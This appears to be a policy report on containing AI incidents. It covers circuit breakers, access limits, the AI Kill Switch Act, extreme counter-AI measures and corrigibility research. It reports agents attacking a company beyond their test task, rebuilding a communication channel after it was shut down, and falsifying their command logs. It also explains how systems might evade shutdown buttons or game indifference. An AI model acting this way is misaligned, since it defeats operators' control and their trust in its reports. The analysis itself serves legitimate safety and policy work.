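| Part of the circuit breaker | What the company has arranged |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agents average more than 6 outside connections each per minute, for two minutes in a row. The normal average is 1.5, and the highest on record is 3. |
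| Automatic action | The network gateway, which the agents can't alter, closes their outside connections and refuses new ones. The agents pause, with their memory and records intact. |
| If the gateway's count fails | The same action follows. |
| Person alerted | The duty engineer gets a phone call, and a deputy gets one if the engineer doesn't answer within five minutes. Neither has to approve the stop, but one of them must approve the reset. |
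| Fallback | Staff telephone urgent orders to suppliers. Routine orders wait. |
| Conditions for reset | The engineer has found and corrected the cause, and the gateway's records show no contact with anyone outside the agents' task. Ten agents have then run for 30 minutes with access only to a test supplier. |

The trigger is an average per agent, so it stays meaningful if the company doubles the number of agents. The trial with ten agents is a simple form of the "safe mode" in which Gruetzemacher would restart systems for diagnosis. Unlike trading on the stock market, the agents don't restart automatically, because a faulty ordering program would probably start repeating its orders again.

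A false alarm might cost $20,000, because it interrupts orders for perhaps an hour and takes up staff time. A missed alarm could cause thousands of duplicate orders and leave hospitals short of supplies, at a cost of $5 million. The company expects one real incident every four years. It is choosing between its trigger of 6 connections per minute and a less sensitive one of 12.

| | Trigger at 6 | Trigger at 12 |
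|---|---|---|
| False alarms per year | 10 | 1 |
| Yearly cost of false alarms | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Share of real incidents missed | 5% | 30% |
| Expected yearly cost of missed alarms | $62,500 | $375,000 |
| Total | $262,500 | $395,000 |

The sensitive trigger is cheaper as long as each false alarm costs less than about $34,700. If staff had no list of suppliers to telephone and a false alarm cost $40,000, the trigger at 12 would be cheaper, with a total of $415,000 compared with $462,500. Gruetzemacher argues that preparing society to withstand containment makes leaders more willing to order it, but thinks this benefit doesn't apply to circuit breakers because nobody has to order them. The example suggests that it does, because a good fallback makes false alarms cheaper, so the company can use a more sensitive circuit breaker that misses fewer real incidents.

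Even with the better trigger, only about one stop in 43 would be a response to a real incident. An engineer who has reset the system after ten false alarms will be tempted to reset it again at the eleventh alarm, much as OpenAI's staff let a run continue on 27 June. This is a good reason to write down the reset conditions beforehand and apply them every time.

This circuit breaker would also miss some incidents. An agent that made a single connection to the wrong company, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in effect, would barely change the average. A rate limit suits runaway processes, but catching a single wrong connection takes a different trigger, such as any connection to an address outside an approved list.

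### When an agent adapts without being an enemy

The supply agents fit Gruetzemacher's idea of an accident, because breaking the connection ends the problem. OpenAI's agents did not, because they soon replaced the message board that the company had taken offline in July 2026. They weren't clearly adversarial in his sense either, since they seem to have been trying to pass a test. His category of emergent autonomous dynamics comes closest, but it describes AI deeply embedded in several kinds of infrastructure, which these agents were not.

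Gruetzemacher writes that a response should still work when detection and verification are poor, but leaves the question of how to tell types of incident apart to future work. It is hard to see how a response could work under those conditions if responders have to identify the type of incident before they know which response to use.

Adaptation can be a problem even in the stock market. In 2016 an advisory subcommittee suggested raising the 7% threshold to 10%, because evidence from China indicated that traders had rushed to sell as prices neared a similar limit there. According to the SEC, the exchanges' study of March 2020 found no sign of this "magnet effect" at 7% or 13%. Still, the limit in China changed the behaviour of traders who were not trying to harm the market. An AI agent that knows about a limit on its activity might also hurry to finish before the limit takes effect.

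A planner doesn't need another category to deal with this. Since the two sets of measures overlap so much, the plan can start like a circuit breaker and end like an escalation ladder when the system's behaviour calls for it. The automatic stop comes first, whatever the cause. The plan then lists observations that rule out a quick reset:

- The circuit breaker trips again after engineers have corrected the supposed cause.
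- The agents look for another way to do what the stop prevented.
- Someone finds altered records or a disabled monitor.

None of these requires a judgement about motive. For example, if the ten supply agents on trial start trying other addresses, the duty engineer keeps all 200 offline and calls a named manager who can shut down the whole data centre. The agents stay off until engineers remove either their reason for the behaviour or their means of repeating it. This approach also fits Somani and colleagues' advice that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures.

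This approach will keep some harmless systems off for longer than necessary, so the plan should set a date by which the manager must either renew the measure, with reasons, or lift it. The latest safe date depends on how long the fallback can last. If staff can manage orders by telephone for three days, engineers have about three days to investigate before keeping the agents off starts to harm patients. The company can work out this limit in advance because it depends on how deeply the agents are embedded in the hospitals' work, which both of Gruetzemacher's matrices measure, and not on the agents' goals.

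### Limiting access beforehand

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), in which Stix and colleagues also proposed their three degrees of loss of control, puts more weight on what happens before an incident. It argues that methods for judging what AI systems can do and tend to do are not yet mature enough to base rules on, so it concentrates on three things that people can control from outside the system.

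**Deployment context** is where people use the system and what for. Responders should establish whether the setting is high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure, military work or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems.

**Affordances** are what a system's tools and surroundings let it do, such as send email or reach the internet. The organisation should check whether the task needs each one, consider every action it could enable, and limit it as far as feasible.

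**Permissions** are what the organisation allows the system to do. They should be the minimum the task requires, and anyone who wants to grant more should weigh the benefit against the loss of human oversight.

Apollo Research adds that very advanced systems might in future manipulate users into granting them more affordances or permissions.

For the supply agents, this would mean letting them contact only the company's approved suppliers and capping the value of any order they place without a person's approval. Both limits would help whether the cause was a website fault, an overreaching agent or a hostile system. Apollo Research intends to cover this range of causes because it expects that loss of control could begin with either a misaligned system or what it calls a "pure malfunction".

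The incidents of 2026 show two weaknesses in relying on such limits. First, a limit can't be relied on unless someone has checked that it works. Anthropic's models were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration fault gave it to them. Second, it is very hard to foresee every action that an affordance could enable. OpenAI's agents needed a service that supplied software packages, and they used it as a message board.

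Apollo Research itself expects the limits to erode as commercial and strategic pressure leads people to give capable systems more access in more important settings. It finds the idea that nothing will ever go wrong highly implausible, and also recommends emergency response plans.

| | Circuit breaker | Escalation ladder | Apollo Research's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people need to know beforehand | What normal activity looks like, and who depends on the system | Which infrastructure the system needs, and who may approve each step | What the task requires, and what each tool makes possible |
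| What they need to know during an incident | Whether a measured quantity has passed its threshold | Whether the system is adversarial, how severe the incident is, and later whether the threat has gone | Whether the limits are still working |
| Main weakness | Harm that doesn't show up in the measured quantity | Slow approval, and measures that last too long | Faulty limits, unforeseen uses and pressure to grant more access |

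The escalation ladder requires the most knowledge during an incident, when people have the least. Apollo Research's approach requires less knowledge at that point than any other, but someone has to do the work for every system in advance, and limits that are too tight can make an agent useless for its job.

Limits also make circuit breakers work better. If the supply agents may contact any address on the internet, the company has to guess how many connections per minute are too many. If they may contact only 30 approved suppliers, the circuit breaker can stop an agent the first time it tries to reach anyone else, long before the attempt affects the group's average.

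## Ordering a shutdown, and what remains if the developer cannot carry it out

Circuit breakers and access limits protect the public only if the company running the agents has installed them. If it hasn't, a government may want to issue a shutdown order, a legally binding instruction to restrict, suspend or stop an AI system. In June 2026 the US government in effect withdrew two Anthropic models worldwide by using export controls, which are meant to regulate what leaves the country. A month later, two members of Congress proposed a power designed for AI emergencies. Both approaches work only if the developer can switch off its system. If it can't, some of the remaining measures are extremely destructive.

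### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The sponsors' print is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI had connected its agents with the attack, so the idea is older than the disclosure. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) nonetheless describes the bill as a direct response to such incidents.

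The bill covers an AI system if the computing power needed to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar mechanism, and together with its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt. The secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, would update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

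Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. In writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider a graduated set of measures for use when there is evidence of a credible risk:

- Slow the system down, or reduce its users' access or its computing power
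- Disable or restrict one of its capabilities
- Suspend it
- Shut it down
- Move the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version

Going back to an earlier version is especially useful after a fault, because a hospital, for example, could keep ordering supplies while engineers examined the newer model. The secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The secretary has to consider the graduated measures but does not have to adopt them.

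Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The four kinds of covered incident all exclude events in structured testing.

1. The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
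3. It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. It enters a "loss-of-control scenario", which means that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill uses "loss of control" much more loosely than the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does, because it includes cases where regaining control may be easy. Its examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting and changing safety restrictions without authorisation. None of the four kinds requires a hostile motive, which fits the incidents of 2026. Only the second kind requires officials to wait for deaths or heavy losses.

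Overreach is a borderline case, because an agent that breaks into a company to finish its assigned task is pursuing its operator's intended goal by unintended means. If the agent broke into a power station, it would probably qualify under the example about disobeying instructions. In a less critical setting, CISA might have to argue that the break-in had become a goal in itself.

Any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company must preserve the system's telemetry (its operating records) and its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Keeping the weights would let investigators rerun the model later. The bill sets no security requirements for storing them, though someone could steal or restart a dangerous model. The company must also notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied with the order. CISA then verifies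 this, for example by inspecting the site, and the secretary reports to Congress.

A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but must obey it in the meantime. The secretary has five days to decide, and an unanswered request counts as refused. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order or conditions for lifting it. This is a serious omission for non-hostile incidents, because engineers may fix a fault within hours while the order stays in force.

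Fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the maximum fine for defying an order is about fifteen times its daily revenue from the system. But the secretary can impose a fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. To force a company to stop quickly, the attorney general would have to go to court.

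On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Democrats had elected Lieu chair of their caucus eight days earlier, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before its term ended in early January. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several rival proposals. The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". This could let the secretary act before any harm occurs, and perhaps against an unreleased model. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write guidelines for discovering, tracking and controlling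 agents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence.

The bills' sponsors also disagree about state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties on matters such as incident reporting. California already requires developers to report some serious incidents and is considering extending that duty. According to Broadband Breakfast, the proposal Trahan summarized in November would instead preserve more protective state laws. Lieu also opposes using federal rules as an upper limit on state rules.

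### Two tests of the bill

It is doubtful whether the Kill Switch Act would have applied to the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began in structured testing, which the bill excludes, and that one of the models was unreleased, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others.

The unreleased model is the smaller obstacle. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not a pre-release model, was also involved. CISA could argue, too, that a covered system is defined only by its computing cost, so once OpenAI qualified through its public models, its unreleased models would also be covered.

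The revenue test may cause more trouble. A company must have earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means a single model, every new model would escape the law from its release until at least the following January, the period when people know least about how it behaves. GPT-5.6, for example, presumably earned nothing in 2025, since OpenAI had still not fully launched it to the public at the end of June 2026, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The secretary could correct this in the first update of the definitions, but it would be safer for Congress to do so.

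The testing exclusion is the main obstacle. OpenAI could argue that everything its agents did was part of a test because they were taking ExploitGym throughout. CISA could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, an adversarial search for a system's flaws, as testing in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's production systems were not part of one. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it.

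Developers need some exclusion for tests, because they deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in them and would probably test less if every result counted as an incident. A better rule would end the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment. That rule would also cover the intrusions by Anthropic's models.

Without the exclusion, the attack would probably have qualified as a covered incident. It killed nobody and presumably cost less than $100 million, but the agents pursued aims that OpenAI had not given them. Some also falsified the recorded results of their commands, which could count as concealment.

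Even then, an order would have come late. Nobody knew until 20 July that it should go to OpenAI, and Hugging Face had cut the agents off a week earlier. The bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, so OpenAI's deadline, counting from 20 July, would have been 4 August, six days after it shut down the last version it found. An order could still have been useful after 20 July, by requiring OpenAI to stop all the models at once and letting CISA check that it had.

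Suppose the agents had used an open-weight model, which Hugging Face at first thought possible. It is unclear whether publishing weights for download counts as offering a system through a mechanism similar to a hosted service. A developer that gives its model away might also earn less than $500 million from it.

If the developer did qualify, it could shut down copies on its own servers but not those that other people had downloaded. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that nobody can practically contain the global spread of an open-weight model once it is published. A large cloud company that hosted the model might qualify separately, in which case the secretary could order it to stop hosting the model. That would stop many commercial copies, but not one on an intruder's own computer. It could also deprive defenders of the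 model. Hugging Face, for example, used an open-weight model to analyse the attack when commercial ones refused.

### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States.

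Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes a company statement that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. He ran a script that tried Fable 5 about once a minute, and the model stopped working just before 10 p.m.

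The government did not publish the order, but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

The government cited national security. By Anthropic's account, it had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it also reports that government researchers tested its safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government was concerned that people would misuse the model, not that the model had exceeded its authority.

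On 26 June the Commerce Department let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the order. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter stops more harmless requests too.

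The order's legal basis was weak. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model over the internet is probably not a release, because the user never sees its weights or source code. The regulation the letter cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from particular countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds.

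| | Export-control order | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for acting | A reported way around a model's safeguards | A covered incident that has already occurred |
| What the government orders | A licence requirement for foreign users | Any proportionate measure, up to a full shutdown |
| Who is told | The company, by private letter | The company, its users and Congress |
| How to challenge it | A lawsuit over disputed export rules | Reconsideration by the secretary, or a named appeals court |
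| When it ends | When the Commerce Department decides | No expiry date or conditions |

The bill's procedure is better in most respects, but it would not have authorised the June order, since tricking a model into finding software flaws is not a covered incident. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that the sponsors cited both the export-control case and the Hugging Face attack as incidents the bill was meant to address. The bill's text clearly covers neither. The bill also leaves the Commerce Department's export powers unchanged, so an administration that could not meet the bill's conditions could use those powers to send another letter.

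Anthropic's response to the June order suggests that a leading developer can already withdraw a hosted model from the public within hours. OpenAI took ten days in July to finish shutting down models in its own research environment, so a legal duty to keep a working shutdown switch would probably help most in internal research environments.

### Objections and the sponsors' case

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He thinks officials are "far more likely" to misuse the shutdown power or create unforeseen problems than to stop an emergency with it.

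The June order gives his worry some support. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out, because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. CNA reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

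Lieu argues that the government needs a "clear authority and process" for stopping rogue models. A public procedure seems safer than an improvised one, but the loss-of-control trigger is so broad that it could cover a shopping assistant that steers customers to the wrong products. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown in that case, but the secretary would be the first to judge proportionality and would also hear the first appeal. Congress could reduce the risk of misuse by narrowing the trigger and adding an expiry date.

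Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better. According to Nairametrics, Lieu answers that companies currently have no legal obligation to maintain a shutdown mechanism. Lieu's argument is stronger, because even a weak minimum is an improvement for a company that has no working switch.

Officials would have a worse false sense of security if they expected the switch to work on downloaded copies or untraced agents. CISA inspects only after an order, which is too late to discover that the switch is broken. Regular drills would reveal such a problem earlier, but the bill does not expressly require them.

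Thierer is less convincing when he describes the Hugging Face attack as a system doing what it was directed to do. METR later found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task.

Disrupting services that depend on the model is harder to avoid. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warned that companies with Fable 5 built into their products could lose service even if they had no foreign staff. Some might not know they depended on it, because some integrations switch to the newest model automatically. Anthropic's other models remained available, but a customer might have to check its contracts and data rules before switching.

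The sponsors answer partly that the bill allows milder measures than a shutdown. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a power to slow systems down as well as stop them. The bill's duty to notify users also improves on the June order. But the notice comes after an order is issued, so a hospital would still need a fallback prepared in advance.

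### When nobody can obey the order

A shutdown order is of little use if responders can't find the developer or if copies of the system are running on other people's machines. Responders can still act on the accounts, computers and connections the system uses. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents without OpenAI's help, and AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agent had left there. A government could ask cloud companies and network operators to take similar steps against particular machines.

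The Kill Switch Act adds little to this, because an order can go only to the covered company involved in the incident. It would probably not reach a data-centre owner that merely rents machines to someone else. Congress could fill the gap with a narrow power to order the owner to disconnect named machines for a few days, which would be much less sweeping than a general power to seize private property.

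Even this might fail if an AI system had spread around the world. Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three extreme measures that a government could in principle take quickly and on its own if such a system posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the paper concludes that none of the three is reliable, and that all involve great uncertainty and severe collateral damage.

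A **global internet shutdown** would stop copies of the system from communicating and reaching new machines. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which exchange lists of the addresses they can reach. If the operators withdrew these lists, traffic between the networks would stop. Egypt's government ordered the country's internet providers to disconnect in January 2011, and most of the country was offline for about five days. No government controls enough operators to do this worldwide, and disconnecting a computer doesn't stop a program already running on it. A shutdown would also interrupt payments, deliveries and hospital systems, along with many of the connections engineers would need for repairs.

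**High-altitude electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion far above the ground produces an intense burst of radio energy that can damage electronics over a very large area. A slower part of the pulse sends currents through long power lines and can damage transformers. The aim would be to disable the computers running the AI system, or the power grid that supplies them.

In 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The test put out some streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometres away, and damaged several satellites. The effect on modern equipment is uncertain, because the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended such American tests before modern electronics existed. An explosion at that height has a direct line of sight to about 3% of the Earth's surface, so covering the whole surface would take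 at least 34 explosions. People would lose electricity, water and communications, perhaps for months. Another nuclear power might mistake the launches for an attack.

**Specialised counter-AI tools.** A government could build a narrow AI program to find and remove copies of the rogue system, or to take over the computing power they need. This could be the least destructive of the three options, because the program might not disrupt a computer's other work. But someone would have to develop and test it before the emergency. It would also need to distinguish dangerous copies from harmless ones, which is difficult when millions of people may be using the same model.

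The Welchia worm, released in 2003, is a simpler and discouraging precedent for a government counter-AI program. It spread between Windows computers, removed another worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's security update, but its searches for more computers clogged many networks. A counter-AI program would also enter computers without their owners' permission, and if it went beyond its instructions, responders would have to contain both it and the original AI.

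### Extreme measures without proof of hostility

These measures are hardest to justify when nobody has established that a system will resist milder ones. A worldwide blackout would harm bystanders just as much if the problem turned out to be a fault an engineer could have corrected. A version of the decision rule for escalation shows how much evidence a government would need. E is now the loss caused by the extreme measure, R is still the loss caused by a quick reset, and D is the extra loss if the system works around whichever response the government chooses. The probability that the system would work around a reset is p, and the rule now also needs q, the probability that the extreme measure would stop such a system.

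The extreme measure has an expected cost of E + p(1 − q)D, and a reset has an expected cost of R + pD. The extreme measure is therefore cheaper on average only when

p > (E − R)/(qD).

Suppose E is 4,000, R is 2 and D is 10,000. The threshold is about 40% if the extreme measure is certain to work, about 80% if it has a 50% chance of working, and over 100% if it has a 30% chance. In the last case, no amount of evidence about the system could justify the measure. Vermeer's doubts about reliability therefore matter as much as the collateral damage.

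Someone who fears human extinction can argue that D is far larger than 10,000. At 1,000,000, with an even chance of success, the threshold drops to about 0.8%, which is a good reason not to rule out extreme measures completely. But a government that acted at that probability would devastate its own infrastructure, and perhaps other countries', unnecessarily in about 124 cases out of 125. Nor can anyone reliably tell a probability of 0.8% from one of 0.1% during an emergency.

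A better rule would require evidence that milder measures have already failed, for example that the system has kept spreading after responders revoked its credentials and disconnected the machines they could find. Most faults would not meet this condition, but an overreaching agent might, and its lack of hostile intent would not make it much less dangerous.

Smith and colleagues identify attribution as a key need in shaping international responses. It would be especially important before any measure that damaged other countries. If the United States disabled another country's power grid to stop an American company's faulty agents, that country could reasonably see this as an attack, even though the original incident was an accident.

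## Proposals that rely on the system accepting interruption

Circuit breakers, shutdown orders and extreme measures all act on an AI system from outside, and responders must plan for the system working around them. Some researchers have instead tried to give the system a reason to let people stop it, or at least no reason to prevent them. This would be especially useful against overreach, where an agent may get around a stop only to finish its task. But most of these proposals are mathematical models or legal arguments, and none has been shown to work in a real emergency.

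### The off-switch game

An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid a shutdown, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied what could outweigh that reason. Their game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. It moves first and has three options:

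- Act at once, bypassing the human
- Tell the human what it plans to do and wait, so that the human can either allow the action or switch the robot off
- Switch itself off

Call the action's value to the human U, which may be negative, and count a shutdown as 0. The human knows U, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes explicit, while the robot knows only how likely each value is. If the human also judges perfectly, the robot can't lose by waiting:

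E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E stands for the average over all the values of U the robot considers possible. On the left, max(U, 0) is the result when the human decides, since the human allows a good action and stops a bad one, which gives 0. The left side is the average result of waiting. On the right, E[U] is the average result of acting at once, and 0 is the result of switching off. The robot has to pick the better of these without knowing U. Waiting is at least as good because the human's choice matches or beats both for every value of U. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

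Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Waiting for a perfect judge yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Now suppose the judge makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e.

This is more than 4 only when e is below one third.

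The more confident the robot is, the more accurate the judge must be for waiting to be worthwhile. If the probability of the good outcome were 0.99, acting would yield 9.7 and waiting 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the judge's error rate, so waiting would be better only if the judge erred less than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a very poor judge, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

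They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve:

gain from waiting = σ²S − |μ|C

Here μ is the action's expected value and σ² measures the robot's uncertainty about that value. S is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of having a human whose decisions depend on the action's value. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

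### What the game suggests about indiscriminate shutdowns

An operator who stops actions regardless of their value gives the robot no reason to wait. If the operator in the example decided by coin toss, waiting would yield 2, while acting at once would yield 4. An overcautious operator, who stops every harmful action but also a share f of the good ones, can have the same effect. Waiting then yields 8(1 − f), which is less than 4 if the operator stops more than half of the good actions.

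Emergency teams have good reason to be overcautious, because the loss from a harmful action may be much greater than 20. A robot that knew this would wait for even a very cautious operator, since with a possible loss of 200, acting at once would yield −32 on average. But responders worry most about a system that has underestimated the harm.

A mistaken stop also matters less if people can reverse it. Suppose the operator reviews each stopped action and lets the good ones go ahead late, when they are worth 9 instead of 10. Waiting then yields 8 − 4.8e. If the operator's first decision is a coin toss, that comes to 5.6, which is still better than acting at once. This is a modest argument for stops that people can reset quickly.

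*Human Control* (2023) gives a set of conditions under which a system that learns people's values in this way will accept shutdown. One is that the human never asks for a shutdown when it isn't needed, and another is that the system knows what the human has observed. Neither is likely to hold in an emergency, when operators may have to stop a system before they understand what it is doing and may hide their evidence from it.

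The off-switch game is a theoretical model, not evidence about present systems. It assumes a robot that aims to benefit the human and treats the human's decision as information about what would do so. Developers don't build today's language models to reason this way, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without asking anyone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limitation of their game, in which the human is the robot's only source of information about its objective. A robot with other sources, such as an agent with internet access, might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself. Designers also cannot simply make a system extremely uncertain about its objective, because it would then be of little use. In the researchers' simulations, this loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

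### When the system is wrong about what people want

A robot in the off-switch game may not know what people want, but the truth is at least among the possibilities it considers. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when it isn't. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the game. In it, a system learns what people value from how they behave.)

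In Carey's example, 10% of systems have a sign error in their code that makes them count a certain harm as a benefit. The error does damage in half of those cases, or 5% of the total. When a person tells one of the faulty systems to shut down, it carries on because continuing looks good under every possibility it considers. The system could use the instruction to choose among those possibilities, but not to learn that they are all wrong.

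Each such failure subtracts 50 from the result, which lowers the average by 2.5. People can gain at most 2 from the system, so the average is negative whatever instructions they give.

Carey then adds a fixed rule that the system must obey a shutdown instruction, whatever it calculates. With this rule, people can get a positive average of 0.9. The rule fails if the system finds a way to avoid situations in which people can give the instruction. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this either, because even a system without the error would shut down and never do anything useful.

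Carey concludes that the earlier mathematical guarantees are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". It would be safer to depend on one small component that people have verified than on the system's whole picture of human values. This seems right for emergency planning. In the hospital supply example, the network gateway is such a component. Engineers can test whether it closes connections far more easily than they can test whether 200 agents have understood what the hospital wants.

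### Corrigibility

The more ambitious aim is a system that accepts correction even when its designers have made mistakes. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the usual incentives to resist. At a minimum, a corrigible system

- tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to change it or turn it off;
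- doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers;
- tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them;
- preserves people's ability to correct it, including when it creates other agents or modifies itself.

This is a demanding standard. A system that stops on command but has left a second agent running would not meet it.

Soares and colleagues tried to write a goal that would make a system respond properly to a single shutdown button. They wanted the system to do its normal work until somebody pressed the button, and then shut down. It should not prevent people from pressing the button or try to get it pressed, and any agents it created should obey the button too.

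A system that places too little value on being shut down has a reason to stop people from using its shutdown button. If it values shutdown too highly, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something harmful so that people will want to stop it.

One proposal is to make the system indifferent to interruption. When somebody presses the shutdown button, the system receives exactly the value it would have expected if nobody had. This removes the simplest reasons to interfere with the button, but Soares and colleagues found that it creates other problems.

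An indifferent system won't give up anything to keep the shutdown button working. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines respond to the button takes even slightly more effort, it will leave that feature out.

The system may also use the button to keep bad outcomes from lowering the value it expects. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, which is worth 10. When the button is pressed, the system gets the value it would expect with the button unpressed, so it now expects 10 in every case. A real system could do the equivalent by planning to do something destructive whenever its work went badly, so that people would stop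 it.

Penalties for deception don't remove the underlying problem, because a system that still gains by misleading its programmers has a reason to look for methods the penalties don't cover.

Shutdown is also hard to define. If the system on the building site stops every machine at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to dismantle what it has built, parts of it must keep running for hours or days. The same problem would arise with an agent halfway through a hospital's orders, and people can settle it in advance by deciding who takes over the work.

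Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that no existing proposal met all their requirements. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson suggest instead building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that this would remove some of the usual reasons for a system to seek power. It could also reveal dangerous abilities, presumably because a system that gained one would use it to shut itself down.

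The obvious danger of a system that wants to be shut down, as Soares and colleagues described, is that it would manipulate people into stopping it. Goldstein and Robinson think designers can overcome this. Such a system would be convenient for a responder, but if it caused harm in order to be stopped, that would itself be an emergency.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addresses a narrower problem in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and learns which ones earn a reward. If people keep interrupting the system, it may learn to avoid the interruptions.

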